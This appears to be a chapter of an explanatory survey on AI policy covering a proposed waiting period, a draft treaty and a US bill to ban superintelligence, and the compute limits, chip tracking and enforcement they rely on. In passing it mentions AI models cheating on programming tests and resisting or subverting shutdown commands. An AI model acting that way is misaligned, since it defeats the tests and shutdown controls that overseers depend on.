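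Whether they would notice depends on what they can test during the waiting period. The period ends on a fixed date unless someone extends it, whereas OpenAI's proposed perplexity limits would stay in place until researchers reached a milestone. A waiting period is easier to define than a capability ceiling because it requires no measure of intelligence. But someone still has to define which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. For example, a better method for catching a model that cheats on programming tests makes the model both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic makes this distinction for itself.

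### Objections from both directions

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they are too weak. He asks who would audit the companies' risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, since a developer could write a report that met the rules without revealing much. He also says companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. His deeper objection is that Amodei treats safety as a matter of careful work and moderate caution. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, even a careful company will build one that doesn't do what people want.

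Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the plan is dangerous for the opposite reason. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects leading companies, which can afford the lawyers, to write the rules in their own favour and so keep out new competitors. Amodei's principles involve outside evaluators and auditors, so the regulator would not be the only source of information, but the principles alone do not prevent a government from delaying a model for political reasons.

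Competition is the main obstacle to longer delays. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads an American rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead. A law that applied to every American company would remove this problem between them, but not between countries. If American developers were two generations ahead and a 90-day wait cut their pace from four generations a year to two, Chinese developers continuing at four would catch up in a year.

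Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking an agreement on safety. He still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that a stop would deprive people of great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

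Only the worry about authoritarian states depends on which countries take part in a pause. Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his objection is that an agreement is hard to get. If he wouldn't, his position depends mostly on the claim that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would learn that he was wrong.

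## A legal ban on building superintelligence

Amodei rejects a full stop, but many people want governments to impose one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, invited the public to sign a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, quoted in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

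The statement doesn't define superintelligence or explain who would enforce the ban. Three longer texts go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued for a ban that would also cover AI of roughly human ability. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress.

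### Defining something nobody has built

The sponsors of the American bill changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that this already covered the leading chatbots. When they introduced the bill, the definition required AI to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It also covers any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

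Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so under the draft agreement, governments are to presume that developers who exceed its training limits without permission are trying to build superintelligence. The limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations in a training run.

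Aguirre wants to keep developers from building systems that combine high degrees of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Such a rule would still allow a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which may be extremely capable but works in one field and takes no action. It would also allow a self-driving car, which acts by itself but can only drive. A chatbot that only answers questions would be allowed too, because it is general but people decide what to do with its answers.

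This is close to Karnofsky's case for tools and has the same problem, since a short program can turn a capable chatbot into an agent. The law would therefore have to cover what people do with a model after its release, or keep the most capable general models away from the public. The draft agreement avoids this problem by limiting training and mostly ignoring how people use existing models.

The agreement and the bill differ most in how much they would stop and for how long:

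| | Draft agreement | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Banned above 10^24 FLOP; needs approval above 10^22 | Banned from 10^25 operations during a pause; needs federal permission afterwards |
| Existing models | People may run them, but further training may not exceed 10^23 FLOP | During the pause, developers may not modify large models or release new ones |
| Still legal | Small training runs, and specialised AI for uses such as medicine and driving | Systems below the threshold, unless they have banned capabilities |
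| Penalties | National penalties for people; sanctions, sabotage or military strikes against states | Up to 20 years in prison; companies may have to dissolve |
| End | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | The pause ends once a new department has its staff and rules; the ban is permanent |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Training a new model with that much compute would be illegal under the draft agreement, but the bill's pause would not cover it. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They set the limit below what the most advanced models use because nobody knows how much compute it would take to produce a dangerous system, and because they expect later methods to produce more capable models with the same compute.

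### Finding the chips

A government can't enforce a training limit unless it knows where the chips are. Under the draft agreement, each country has 120 days to locate and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely, but must house them in monitored buildings.

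Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore do some unapproved training, but would need a long time to exceed the main limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They propose finding these smaller clusters through sales records, interviews, and asylum for whistleblowers.

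Inspectors must then check what the registered chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so slow cables can prevent training while keeping existing services available. For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the plan in writing on site. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

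New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Under the agreement, monitors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered building.

An Executive Council makes the agreement's decisions, and at first its only members are the United States and China. It acts by consensus, even when it orders an inspection of a suspicious site or rules that a country has broken the agreement. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratories. Doing so would look very suspicious, and the draft lets both countries keep spying on each other to check compliance. But if one of them cheated, the other would have to act alone, because the cheating country could block any action by the council.

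The bill gives these tasks to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could inspect models before release and order a dangerous one disconnected, modified or made inoperative. Sanders and Casar also want it to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, "like subverting shutdown commands". Nobody has a reliable way to do this for highly capable systems, because it would require solving much of the corrigibility problem. The department could still refuse permission to a model that resists shutdown in tests, even if nobody knows how to fix it.

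People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter.

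### How a compute limit weakens

A fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models every year as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could use the same amount of computation to train a model that would have needed 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much at the start. If efficiency improved sixfold a year instead, the multiple would be 216.

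To keep the most capable legal model at the same level, governments would have to lower the limit just as quickly. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the limit would have to fall as follows:

| Years after the start | Limit if efficiency triples each year | Limit if efficiency grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
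| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

Small unregistered clusters also become a problem. A model that takes 16 H100s two years to train at the start would take them 27 days three years later at the threefold rate, and less than four days at the sixfold rate. To keep the original level of protection at the threefold rate, governments would by then have to register any cluster more powerful than 0.6 of an H100, and before long they would be monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

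Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to the same 2024 estimate. A government that revised its limit once a year might not learn of a similar invention until someone had used it.

Under the bill, the head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. If efficiency tripled steadily each year and the department lowered the threshold to match, the limit would never be out of date by more than a factor of three. The draft agreement would let its technical body test newly trained models and lower the limits immediately in an emergency. An emergency reduction would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

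Scher and colleagues don't think adjustments are enough, so their draft would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small clusters, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Governments could forbid people to fund, publish or teach the most dangerous work. Research on specialised uses such as drug discovery would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

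A ban on building superintelligence would have some precedent in American law. Since 1946, the law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default, even if a private person discovers it. It is unsettled whether this secrecy is compatible with the right to free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could decide. A ban on AI research would probably raise the same question on a much larger scale, since much of the knowledge is already public.

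Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people and track where they work. A handful of researchers with ordinary computers and an unusual idea would be much harder to find. The research ban would slow progress under the limits, but nobody knows by how much, so the limits would probably still have to fall.

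A compute limit also assumes that models already in use can't do much to improve their successors. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, these didn't seem capable enough to advance superintelligence substantially. More than a year later, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If the agreement took effect now, inspectors might have to check for new training and also monitor what existing models were working on. Scher and colleagues warn that this monitoring would be more invasive and might not be reliable.

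Their main reason for not waiting is that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. A pause near the point of danger seems less disruptive, but if it comes too late, it has to control the use of AI as well as its training.

### What the time is for

Scher and colleagues hope to use the delay mainly for alignment research. They suggest ending the restrictions after researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. They might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, which could take years to meet even if alignment proved easy.

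The first condition is hard to judge because a method that works on models below the limit may fail on a far more capable one. Wentworth had the same worry about alignment proposals written by AI, which nobody can fully test without building the superintelligence. Still, a long record on models below the limit would be better evidence than companies have now. Researchers could keep studying existing models and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP, which leaves room to test methods such as Hudson's transformation.

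The ban on research could hinder work on alignment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes models follow instructions better, which helps with safety but also makes them more useful. Officials would have to decide whether a new method of this kind was alignment research or a banned improvement in capabilities.

Yudkowsky has also proposed using the time to enhance human intelligence, so that more capable researchers can work on alignment. If the enhancement had to start before birth, these researchers would need at least 20 years to grow up. That helps explain why some supporters of a ban think in terms of decades, while Amodei hopes to gain a year or two.

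The draft agreement has no expiry date, so it would continue if alignment proved insoluble. Its members would meet every three years to review it. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, a prohibition would also continue for as long as the public objected, even if scientists were satisfied. A comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cites a poll in which 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

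The bill is stricter about superintelligence and looser about less capable AI. Its ban on superintelligence has no end condition, so even a complete solution to alignment would not lift it unless Congress changed the law. Its pause on other advanced AI ends when the department has enough staff and has written its safety rules, and the department could meet both conditions before anyone knows how to align AI.

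### Countries that don't sign

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want almost every country to join. Members could buy AI chips and keep using AI under supervision, while outsiders could not buy chips or the machines that make them.

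The draft lists "Protective Actions" that members could take against a country that builds superintelligence anyway. Members would normally try sanctions first, but could then sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb data centres. They must use no more force than necessary and stop when the threat is over. Scher and colleagues cite the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

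The proposal also mentions North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. To make leaving the agreement much harder, it would require a country to give 12 months' notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters, and the country would still face Protective Actions afterwards. This might work against a small country, but an air strike on a nuclear power's data centre could start a war as terrible as many of the disasters the agreement is meant to prevent. The agreement would last between the United States and China only as long as each believed that cheating was worse for itself than for its rival.

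The bill can bind only people and companies subject to American law. It makes international agreements an aim of US policy and supports export controls, but the domestic ban would apply whether or not other countries followed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could then lose its lead in about six months.

### The day the limits end

Lifting a ban could also cause the sudden jump in capability that Stein-Perlman fears from a perplexity limit. Suppose the limit stays at 10^24 FLOP for five years while factories keep making chips. If companies are then allowed to train with 10^26 FLOP, they can use 100 times as much computation as the day before. If researchers have also secretly found methods that are 10 times as efficient, the new models will have the equivalent of 1,000 times as much. People would have no experience with models of intermediate capability.

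To reduce this risk, the draft lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, and its research ban is supposed to keep better methods from accumulating. The council could also raise the training limit in small steps and test models at each one, although the draft doesn't set a schedule. None of this helps if the agreement collapses suddenly. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down chip production and decommissioning existing chips. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people would lose the use of safe AI.

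### Who would control the ban

Le Pogam objects to Amodei's plan because nobody aligns the officials who have the power to stop AI. The objection applies more strongly to a ban, under which governments would know where every large cluster was, approve training code, and keep lists of researchers. The draft also lets the Executive Council amend the agreement without a vote by the other members, so at first two governments would set the rules for everyone.

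Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They also note that democratic governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research.

The comparison works only if superintelligence is close and someone could control it. If it is far off, the ban creates real powers to prevent a distant danger. If nobody could control it, the main danger is extinction, and who owns the company hardly matters. In either case, a ban needs legal limits on what officials may do with the information they collect. The draft provides for confidentiality but leaves most of the detail to later annexes.

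### The lives lost to delay

About 60 million people die every year, and a superintelligence that served people well might be able to save many of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known, now gives great weight to the lives superintelligence might save. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He writes that everyone now alive will die anyway if nobody builds it, in a passage that Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 445*.

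Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist. For example, suppose a person would live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,000 more with a successful one, but would die at once if it went wrong. If the chance of disaster is p, building it gives her an expected (1 − p) × 1,000 years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below 96%.

A ban with an end date would allow superintelligence to be built later and more safely, which is a third option besides building it now or never building it. Suppose 1% of the people now alive die each year, and building superintelligence today carries a 20% chance of disaster. Building it now saves an expected 80% of the people now alive. If a year of research cuts the risk to 18%, waiting that year saves 0.99 × 0.82, or 81.2%. If a second year cuts the risk only to 17.5%, waiting both years saves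 80.9%, so it would be better to build after the first. Under these assumptions, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

A halt of 30 years has to achieve much more. If a quarter of the people now alive die during it, at most 75% can benefit. The result then depends mainly on how dangerous superintelligence would be today:

| Risk if built now | Share saved now | Risk after 30 years must be below |
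|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | No reduction is enough |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 87% |

Scher and colleagues often argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt, which they say may last decades. The first row of the table contradicts this if only people now alive count and superintelligence would give them such long lives. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely can still favour a long halt for purely selfish reasons.

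Counting future generations changes the answer again. Suppose ten more generations, each as large as the present one, will live if humanity survives. A 10% chance of extinction then means losing 1.1 generations on average, while the 30-year halt means losing a quarter of one. In a note with the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says this wider perspective would matter to an overall judgement, but he left it for later work that he may never do. He also advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers. One argument for the narrower view is that governments rarely give much weight to people who may live thousands of years from now.

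The benefits are uncertain too, because nobody knows whether superintelligence could extend life by centuries or whether everyone would get the treatment. Specialised medical AI, which the draft agreement permits, might deliver part of the benefit during a ban, and any lives it saved would reduce the number lost by waiting.

Under many of the assumptions Bostrom models, the best plan is to move quickly at first, and a pause may make sense near the end, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody knows where the end is. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

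### The bill in Congress

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the legislation, but the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills went to committee and were still there after the November elections.

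Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in those elections. Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters in the House, then called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda from the first day. Voters also passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, but Landes points out that they were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise, which is not the same as wanting to ban superintelligence.

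The present bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. The bills would also need President Trump's signature. His administration rejects compulsory licensing of new models before release, and the bills would require federal approval for the most advanced ones. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member voted.
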